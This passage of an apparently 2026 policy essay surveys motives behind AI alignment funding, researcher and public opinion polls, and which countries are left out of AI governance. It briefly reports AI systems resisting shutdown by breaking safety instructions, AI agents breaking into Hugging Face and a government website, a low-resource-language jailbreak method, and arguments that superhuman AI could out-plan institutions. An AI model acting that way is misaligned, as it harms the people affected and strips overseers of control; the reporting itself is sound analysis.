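Burnham told MPs that people in the AI labs had also said intervention was needed. This could be a warning from the people who know most about the technology, or an attempt by companies to shape the rules they will have to follow.

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, but 40% for a start-up with $50 million, which might give up.

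David Sacks called Amodei's November plan for a frontier AI law "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is plausible at first glance because the plan would raise every frontier developer's costs and could protect Anthropic's lead.

In October 2025, Sacks had already accused Anthropic of a capture strategy based on "fear-mongering". Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that it had supported exempting developers with under $500 million in annual revenue from the main duties in California's SB 53. With such an exemption, the start-up in the example would pay nothing. A company that grew to $500 million would pay 4% of its revenue, a burden that is unlikely to keep it out of the market.

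The November plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training, which the company would be unlikely to ask for if it wanted to escape control. People with no AI products to sell want similar or stricter rules. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, has asked governments to license frontier AI.

Safety advocates have made the opposite complaint about Anthropic's draft bill, that it would restrain developers too little. Weak rules can also be a form of capture, since a company can point to them when anyone asks for stronger ones. A law could have both faults if it required expensive paperwork from every developer but gave no one real power to stop a dangerous model. So whether a proposal amounts to capture depends more on its text than on who wrote it.

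In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle explained how people with different motives can favor the same rule. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they objected to drinking, and bootleggers benefited because legal shops had to close. The bootleggers' profits didn't make the Baptists insincere or show whether the bans were good for anyone else. A coalition for AI safety can likewise include people who fear AI and people who expect to profit from the rules.

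The White House accord looks more like an exchange of favours than Amodei's plan does. It was meant partly to address Americans' fears about AI, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. Local opposition had made it harder to build data centres, and Trump backed their rapid expansion on the day of the signing, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies accepted voluntary controls and got political support for the data centres they needed. They would also have a head start if the government turned the accord into law.

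### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic has not captured the Pentagon, even if it has captured other parts of the US government. The company asked for assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

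The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, calling it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

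The dispute is partly about alignment itself. A developer that can train a model to refuse terrorists can also train it to refuse military orders. Anthropic regards this ability as a safeguard, while the Pentagon sees it as a way for a supplier to overrule its customer. Both want AI that reliably acts as intended, but they disagree about whose intentions should count. A government and a company could therefore fund the same alignment research and then fight over how to use the results.

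Four days after the appeals court's ruling, Amodei signed the White House accord alongside Trump. He may have thought the accord worthwhile on its merits, but a company that has just lost to the government in court also has reason to show that it can cooperate. None of the five explanations quite covers this motive, because each depends on partners being free to stay out.

### What membership suggests about motives

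Fear of the risk best explains why philanthropic funders back the Alignment Project. They have no AI products to sell and gain little from faster adoption, although some large AI safety donors hold shares in AI companies. The need for resources best explains why the members joined one fund, where Amazon's computers, OpenAI's cash and AISI's staff support the same research.

If fear were the only motive, more governments would have joined the fund. Twenty countries signed the Call for Control in September, but only two of them, Australia and Canada, back it. Both belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with Britain, so the fund's membership fits the idea that governments join for national advantage. It also fits a simpler explanation, that officials find it easier to work with people they already trust. Canada's decision to spend its money at home is better evidence that national advantage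 is a motive.

The goal of wider adoption explains how ministers describe the fund better than it explains the grants. The desire for influence over rules explains the grants least well, because paying for mathematical proofs about AI gives a company little say in legislation. It explains the Paris Declaration much better, because companies that signed the declaration will help design a common framework for testing frontier models, including their own.

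Dates and membership lists can't prove any of this. A government may draft an agreement for months before an incident makes it look like a response, and the lists leave out organisations that refused to join. Separating the motives would require the drafts and private messages, or a case in which different motives would lead to different actions. Liam Byrne, a British MP, raised one such case when he told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A company protecting its lead would want to hide that evidence, whereas one moved only by fear of the risk would want other developers to read it, unless the details could help someone misuse its models.

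## What AI researchers and the public think

The Alignment Project's partners have their own reasons to call alignment urgent. The opinions of researchers and members of the public who gain nothing from the fund are better evidence of how widely people share that view. Pollsters have asked thousands of them about AI, but rarely about alignment by name.

Someone can believe that alignment is hard without believing that it is urgent, that it deserves more funding, or that any particular group is responsible for it. A researcher might think alignment is very hard but not yet urgent, because dangerous systems are decades away. Another might think it is urgent but want AI companies to pay for all of it. The UK government's July 2025 statement is true of researchers only if most of them think alignment work is urgent, want more of it and see it as a shared responsibility.

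### Important and hard, but perhaps not urgent

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) contains the most direct questions about alignment. It reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences, about 15% of those contacted. Some respondents read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may follow a request literally and still not do what people wanted, then answered three questions about it.

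In 2023, 54% of the AI researchers surveyed said alignment was a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% said it was harder or much harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than those other problems.

Those answers may be out of date. The same respondents thought AI would need about 27 years to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September 2026, less than three years after they answered. Anyone who thought alignment could wait because powerful AI was far away now has good reason to reconsider.

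*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey from University College London (UCL). The UCL team contacted 99,516 people who had written AI papers between 20 June and 22 July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses from people in 92 countries. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the written answers into 51 categories.

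| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that public debate exaggerates how much researchers worry about extreme risks. The figures for these risks are small partly because they are split across so many categories. Alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment add up to as much as 12%, more than any single category in the table. The true figure may be lower because some answers fell into more than one category. But it is just as reasonable to combine malicious and inappropriate use, which come to about 20%. However one groups the answers, most researchers in 2024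 worried more about how people would use AI than about AI acting on its own.

The UCL survey also let respondents name only one worry, so a small share of answers doesn't mean that few researchers care about a problem. Fewer than 9% of the answers named misinformation, but when Grace and colleagues let people rate 11 scenarios separately, 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Similarly, a researcher who named misinformation in the UCL survey could still have wanted governments to double their spending on alignment.

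Researchers who expect very powerful AI are more likely to worry about controlling it. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) is inevitable. About 5% of those who agreed named alignment or existential risk as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. But those who agreed were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting powerful AI does not reliably make people cautious.

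*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that many knew little about the core ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading about AI safety might make them more concerned, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about it, so the correlation isn't very good evidence that the concern is justified.

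### Who should pay and who should answer for the harm

Support for more funding is stronger. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% of the 1,329 researchers asked wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more than it did. The survey defined safety research broadly, from policy research on AI's public benefits to work on long-term existential risks, so respondents may have had different parts of it in mind. A second version of the question added work on reducing bias, and the answers hardly changed. The result is good evidence that researchers want more safety research, but weaker evidence that they want more alignment research.

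In the UCL survey, two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. This resembles the argument that whoever creates a danger should pay to remove it, although being responsible for harm is not quite the same as having to fund research. A majority also thought the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Someone who held both views might want companies to fund the research but let others choose the projects.

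*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, an older survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, also found high trust in international organisations. But researchers who trust an organisation to govern AI may not believe that every country must help pay for it. There is no direct measurement of academic opinion on the most important part of the UK government's sentence, because none of these surveys included a question about whether governments, companies, universities and philanthropists share responsibility for expanding alignment research.

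### How much the researcher surveys can bear

Most of the people invited to these surveys did not answer. If 70% of the 15% who answered Grace and colleagues want more safety research, but only 40% of the rest do, the figure for everyone contacted would be about 45%, a minority. There is no evidence that the two groups differ that much, but a survey with a 15% response rate can't rule it out.

The problem is worse in the UCL survey, where the analysed answers come from about 4% of the researchers invited. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that matches the share who started the questionnaire. The survey was only in English. Because 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, it is a better guide to academics than to people at AI companies. It includes 714 researchers from low- and middle-income countries, but 60% of them named China or India,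 which leaves fewer than 300 people from the other 45 countries in that group.

The wording of a survey question can affect the results as much as the choice of respondents. Grace and colleagues asked one group how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group how likely this is to happen because humans can't control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it is one way for the first to happen. Mentioning control seems to have made respondents think of a danger they had overlooked or given little weight.

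O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for such probabilities. They argue that the format treats researchers as if they could see the future, hides how uncertain they are, and leaves no room for people who would describe the risks differently. They also note that the organisation behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk. These criticisms of the forecasts are fair, but they apply less well to the questions about whether alignment is important or hard, which researchers can answer without predicting anything.

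Opinion about the danger also seems to change more slowly than the technology. Between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, researchers brought forward by 13 years their estimate of when machines would outperform people at every task, but their median estimates of the risk of extinction did not change. It is unclear whether the incidents of summer 2026 changed researchers' minds about alignment.

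### What scientists have written together

Unlike a survey, which counts individual opinions, a joint document shows what a group of scientists was willing to publish together. How much we can learn from it depends partly on how the organisers chose the group and handled disagreements.

More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and its independent writers decide its content. They assess the evidence without recommending policies, so they have little reason to hide disagreements. Bengio and colleagues write that experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is. Some find it implausible, some expect it, and others think it unlikely but serious enough to prepare for. The report is good evidence that scientists consider the risk worth studying but disagree about its size.

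The Singapore Consensus shows more agreement because its organisers sought it. The first edition came out of an April 2025 conference with participants from 11 countries. They commented on drafts, and the organisers aimed for research priorities that most participants could support. This is a sensible way to write a research agenda, but it obscures how divided the field is because the most contested ideas are dropped first. The participants were also agreeing about which problems researchers should study, and a scientist could support every item on the list without thinking that any government is obliged to fund it.

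The International Dialogues on AI Safety are invitation-only meetings of senior Chinese and Western scientists. Participants have included Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists. Their statements go further on money and duties than the other documents do. In October 2023, participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund independent research in at least the same proportion. A third of Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026 would be over $3 billion, about three times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in all of 2026.

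In Venice in September 2024, the group described AI safety as a global public good and called for international research funds supported by states, philanthropists and companies. The UK government announced something similar ten months later. A July 2025 meeting in Shanghai was specifically about alignment and human control.

The dialogues are the best evidence that concern about alignment exists in both China and the West. They are weaker evidence of how common it is in either, because organisers invite people who already take the risk seriously, and a short statement that everyone signs doesn't record what they argued about. Treating the documents as separate signs of consensus would also count some of the same people several times. Bengio, for example, chairs the international report, helped write the first Singapore agenda, takes part in the dialogues and advises the Alignment Project.

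### Researchers who would start elsewhere

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation based on different priorities. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the speed of this transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in the technology.

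Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They think people who expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases ignore this delay, while defenders of existing institutions only point it out. Kapoor and colleagues would rather ask whether some testing could be done in computer simulations and how regulators should change.

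Kapoor and colleagues want many kinds of protection against harm from AI, "of which alignment is only one part", because they expect very capable models to remain widely available. Even if every leading company aligned its models perfectly, a criminal could still use a less careful developer's model, or modify one that anyone can download. Kapoor and colleagues consider resilience, which roughly means society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected of these protections and want to make it central.

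Narayanan and Kapoor made a fuller case in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as something like a separate species. They argue that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email to a bank's customers, for example, could come from a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters and the bank's own checks can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people would give great power to a system that badly misread its instructions, since it would fail at smaller tasks first.

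Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which would leave institutions less time to adapt. They think progress has been much faster on tasks where success is easy to check than on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The test is useful, but it covers only the agents of 2026, and the reviewers might reach a different verdict in a year.

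Those who put alignment first reply that this underestimates how capable AI will become. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that AI will not stop at human ability. In Go, they point out, AI went within a year from never having beaten a professional to never losing to the best ones. They expect an AI that far surpasses people in science and strategy to pursue goals, and they think those goals would very probably be wrong because nobody knows how to give it the right ones. Ordinary institutions would then offer little protection, since the AI could out-plan the people who run them.

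oliviahelens' *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another response to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, also stresses the urgency of governance and technical progress on alignment. It suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but the essay could still be right.

Much of this disagreement is about how many chances society will get. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, hospitals, banks and regulators can learn from each accident before the next one, and investment in resilience is useful. If the first truly dangerous system can prevent anyone from correcting it, society won't get a second chance, so alignment has to work beforehand. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident fits either view, because the agents pursued the wrong goal but did little enough damage for people to learn from it.

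The dissent is more compatible with the UK government's claim than it first appears. Kapoor and colleagues accept that alignment is part of the answer, but their own priorities are largely institutional. Because the government called alignment one of the most urgent *technical* problems, they could agree with it and still think the money would do more good elsewhere. Bensinger and colleagues, who fear misalignment far more, think expanding the research field would not be enough. They want an aggressive policy response to prevent anyone from building superintelligence with today's methods.

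*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes the more radical position stated in its title. If alignment is solvable but insufficient, the Alignment Project is worth funding alongside other protections. The case for expanding the field is much weaker if alignment can't be solved at all, though finding that out would itself be a valuable result.

### What people in 25 countries think

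Pollsters have asked the public more often who should regulate AI than who should make it safe. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025, as well as 3,605 Americans that March and 5,023 that June. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited.

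Pew's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that a median of 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese people trusted China. If people distrust the United States and China, where companies build most frontier AI, their own governments may find it harder to win public support for an agreement that depends on both countries.

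People in several poorer countries were more trusting. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, India and Kenya trusted the United States, while most European publics did not. Kenyans, Nigerians and South Africans were also more likely to trust China than to distrust it. But income doesn't explain all the differences in trust. Israelis were among those who trusted the United States most, and no more than about a third of people in Brazil, Mexico and Argentina trusted the EU.

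People in poorer countries had also heard less about AI. About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard or read a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Yet 89% of Indians trusted their government to regulate AI, against 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. Many of those Indians were probably expressing confidence in their government more than a view about AI.

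Pew interviewed people face to face in all the poorer countries and mostly by phone or online in the richer ones. If people give more polite answers to an interviewer in their home, some of the difference between rich and poor countries comes from how the interviews were done. China was not one of the 25 countries surveyed, so the results can't show what people there think.

Trust in a regulator is also very different from support for alignment research. Other international polling has the same gap. The public-opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several surveys and tracks more than 30 countries, has headings on jobs, AI companions, trust and regulation, but none on alignment.

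### American opinion after the summer of 2026

Recent American polls come closer to the question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) two days after AP-NORC finished its interviews. An earlier Future of Life Institute poll (2025) asked about a pause.

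| Poll | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labow | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 US adults | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast; about 25% about right; 8% too slow |
| Labow | Same | Keeping AI under human control as a government priority | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
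| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% support; 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Same | What US AI companies should do | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025; US adults | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support |

The answer about human control is the closest evidence of public support for alignment, and it holds across party lines. But respondents could call any number of things important, and support for having the government protect workers was about as high. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose between two risks, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. The researchers in the UCL survey seem to rank these risks in the same order.

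Poll results can depend heavily on the options offered. Just under two-thirds of respondents supported a pause when the Future of Life Institute asked about one, but only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop development when they could choose to slow it instead. The polls also differ in date and wording, so the options may not explain the whole gap. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it.

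For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report by the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, pollsters asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June to choose between options. Most options came with the strongest objection to them. Voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation. The questions were fair, and they tested support better than asking whether people like safety, because they reminded voters of the drawbacks. But respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, while AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling.

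Public opinion seems to have changed little after AI agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March, before the break-ins. People may have been worried already, or they may not see the break-ins as relevant to their own lives.

Americans are clearer about who should not be in charge. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither main party to do a good job of handling AI. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, the top three answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. That fits a shared international responsibility quite well,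 although the question did not cover who should pay.

### Whether learning about AI changes people's minds

Most people who answer these polls have spent little time on the subject, so their answers might change if they heard the arguments. Deliberative exercises test this by recruiting a cross-section of the public, giving them balanced information and time to discuss it with one another and with experts, and asking them the same questions before and after.

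In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta ran an online deliberative poll with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants were somewhat more positive about AI's effects afterwards. Most would accept humanlike chatbots if users know they are talking to a machine. Meta sponsored the exercise and the subject was chatbots, so it is weak evidence of what people think about alignment. But it suggests that people who learn more about AI don't always become more afraid of it.

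*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is closer to the subject but less representative of the public. The event was at Harvard, and its attendees were likely more interested than most people, so a change in their views would be a poor guide to everyone else's. The study's comparison between groups is more useful. In 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement.

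The students may have known more about AI, heard more arguments against the statement, or been younger and more hopeful about technology. The two surveys were also a year apart. Researchers would have to take ordinary people from several countries through the arguments about alignment, including who should pay for it, to learn whether an informed public would accept the responsibility that the UK government described.

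## Which countries and groups are left out

The UK government described an agreement among people around the world, but a government that nobody consulted has neither agreed nor disagreed. So it matters how many countries have taken part in international work on AI safety, and whether the others chose not to.

### Attempts to count

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of a United Nations expert advisory body, examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states belonged to none of them. All 29 countries in the UN's Western group belonged to at least one, compared with 6 of 54 in Africa.

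The choice of initiatives explains part of this gap. Several came from clubs such as the G7, the G20 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The others included the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. The experts left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two UN General Assembly resolutions, which had support from nearly every country. They also found that only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all seven initiatives, but no other country could have, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers.

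The figure of 118 is also out of date. Eighty-six countries supported the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, so far fewer countries would be missing from a new count that included it. But that declaration doesn't mention loss of control, and supporting it gives a country little say on alignment.

In a second count, the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), a Chinese ranking of 40 countries introduced by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lists six governments as having joined all five international efforts it covered: Britain, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The World Internet Conference later wrote that these six had "signed" all five, but only four were declarations, two of them about military AI. The fifth was the first meeting of the network of AI safety institutes. Countries without an institute had little reason to attend.

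The safety index's sample makes it a poor guide to the poorest countries. South Africa is the only African country included, so the index leaves out Kenya, which signed the Bletchley Declaration and helped found the network of AI safety institutes. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) say a related ranking of 40 countries, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, covers a range of regions and income levels, but its lowest income group is lower-middle income.

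According to the index, 15 of the 40 governments had joined none of the five efforts. They include Finland and Norway, two rich countries whose leaders launched the Call for Control the following year, so not joining is weak evidence that a country is poor or doesn't care. Joining all five doesn't show much commitment either, since the index found no government strategy for preventing existential risks in any of the 40 countries.

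In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) review treaties, declarations, standards and summits to see what part the "Global Majority" played in them, by which they mean marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. This leaves more to their judgement than counting a sample would, but it picks up activity that counts of Western-led initiatives miss. In April 2025, for example, a summit in Rwanda produced an Africa Declaration on AI that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed. Most of those governments would appear in the UN's figures as belonging to none of the initiatives counted.

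### How a country ends up outside

Exclusion often starts with the host's guest list. When France held the G7 summit in June 2026, it involved five partner countries, including Kenya and India. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that France also invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and other companies to discuss AI with the leaders over lunch. This gave the companies access to the leaders that most governments did not have. Governments outside such a meeting usually see its text only when it is finished, and can then only choose whether to sign it.

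Accepting an invitation also costs money. In about six weeks that summer, officials who followed AI could have gone to meetings in France, Washington, Geneva and Shanghai. If a ministry sent three people on three such trips a year, at $6,000 per person per trip, it would spend $54,000, which is trivial for a rich country. But if only four people in the ministry work on AI, each trip also leaves one person to do everything else.

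Those who do attend may have little to say about the technical questions. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. The World Internet Conference says that, relative to income, AI chips cost African buyers 10 to 30 times as much as buyers in developed countries.

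The UN panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Officials who can't run their own tests have to rely on a company's account of how its model behaves, and can contribute little when others negotiate how to test models. Hiring specialists is difficult because they can earn more elsewhere. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad.

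Language is another barrier. Okolo and Raji note that many of the best AI courses are in English, so a talented student who doesn't speak it may never become the expert a ministry would send. Models also tend to be less safe in languages with little training data. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. When they tried several of these languages for each request, GPT-4 helped 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English.

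That result is old and newer models may do better, but it shows how a gap in language coverage can hurt everyone. Zulu speakers get a model with weaker safeguards, and a criminal in London can use free translation software to exploit the same weakness.

Grant rules can then keep out researchers who have overcome the earlier barriers. Because the Alignment Project pays in arrears, a university with a year-long £300,000 project might have to find the first £25,000 itself, which is easier for a university in Cambridge than for one in Kampala. Such rules, and AISI's preference for applicants with a track record, may partly explain why all 60 grants went to eight countries.

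These barriers reinforce one another. A country without computing power trains few specialists, so it wins few grants and has few people to suggest when organizers decide whom to invite next.

### Absent, unheard or unwilling

According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, more than 100 countries have no meaningful voice in AI governance. A country can lack a voice because it didn't take part in the discussions or because the other participants ignored it. Other countries are absent because they refused to join.

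The United States, Britain and China have each attended a summit and declined to sign its statement. The hosts need not worry that they left these countries out, because each had a chance to argue for a different text and was powerful enough for its refusal to matter.

A country that takes part without influence is harder to identify than one that is absent. According to Okolo and Raji, Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but none had signed it by July 2025. They may have failed to get what they wanted, or they may not have finished their domestic procedures. The best test of influence would be to compare drafts and see whether a country's requests changed the text. Negotiators rarely publish their drafts, so outsiders usually rely on attendance lists, which make participation look more equal than it is.

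The remedy depends on why a country is left out. Travel money helps officials who can't afford to attend, but not those who attend and are ignored. To address that second problem, Okolo and Raji recommend rotating the leadership of international forums and building centres of policy expertise in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta. A government that refuses to join needs a better offer, since another invitation is unlikely to help.

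### The UN's scientific panel

The UN has tried to include countries that were not invited to other AI meetings. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue where all member states could discuss the panel's findings.

The panel has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to IT-Online. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines, co-chair it. Eight members come from African countries. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and no other country has more than one. The members come from a much wider range of countries than the Alignment Project's advisers do.

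Several members of the panel work outside the countries they are listed under, so the panel is less geographically spread out than it appears. Rita Orji, listed under Nigeria, is a professor in Canada, and Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, teaches at Princeton. They may still know far more about AI in Nigeria and Senegal than a colleague who grew up in Toronto, but their careers are also examples of the migration that Okolo and Raji describe.

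In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the panel warns that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that some systems in laboratories have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It gives equal attention to existing problems, such as deepfakes, threats to jobs and chatbots that tell users what they want to hear.

The panel's report is probably the best evidence that concern about control extends beyond a few rich countries, at least among experts. The panel's members include scientists from Burkina Faso, Iran, Pakistan and Russia, as well as from the two leading AI powers. They describe the report as a broad consensus, though no member has to endorse every point. They serve in a personal capacity, so their agreement does not commit any government. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs deliberately made no policy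 recommendations, because these would have politicised the panel's work. The first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. On its website, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the United Nations promised that every country would have "a seat at the table". According to the United Nations, 163 countries sent delegations, so about 30 did not. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a higher figure of more than 170 countries, which may include some whose delegates registered but didn't attend.

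Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Most UN members are developing countries, so the governments' ranking is a fair indication of what less-resourced states want most. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, likewise asks for money and measurable progress in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

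A government can rank capacity first and still support safety. If Ghana trained ten engineers to test AI models, it would be building capacity and making AI safer at the same time. But that ranking weakens the claim that the world agrees on the urgency of alignment, because many governments seem to think their most urgent problem is depending on technology they can't build, inspect or adapt.

The Dialogue's two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary in September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw countries converging:

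- AI has great promise but also wide-ranging effects that countries must weigh.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Everyone involved must protect human rights throughout an AI system's life, and especially protect children.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these points mentions alignment or loss of control, and none would require a company to change a model. They also aren't promises, because the summary is the co-chairs' own account of the meeting.

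### Why universal agreement is hard

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything substantial.

Agreeing on a text quickly becomes harder as more countries take part. Suppose each country has a 98% chance of accepting a particular sentence, whatever the others do. Three countries would all accept it 94% of the time, twenty would 67% of the time, and all 193 would only 2% of the time. Real governments negotiate in groups, so their chances are better. But negotiators also improve their chances by deleting any sentence that somebody dislikes, and they usually start with the sentences that would cost someone money.

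Countries in Geneva split over human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the statement from the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). *Dialogue as Governance* found more promise in the recurring theme of universal access to AI together with the ability to govern it.

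The General Assembly can pass resolutions without unanimity, but they generally don't bind members. Even one that passed 190 to 3 would change little if the United States voted against it.

The Dialogue's next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, are supposed to look for common understandings on priorities. This is the last session under the current mandate, so governments would have to agree to continue the Dialogue.

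### China's organisation and its American rival

China is building an alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters.

The organisation offers its members help building their own AI. Tanner and colleagues summarise China's pitch as a partnership to narrow the "intelligence gap" rather than an exclusive club. At the same conference, Chinese officials published a plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security. This offer is more attractive than a British fund for alignment research to a government that ranked capacity first in Geneva.

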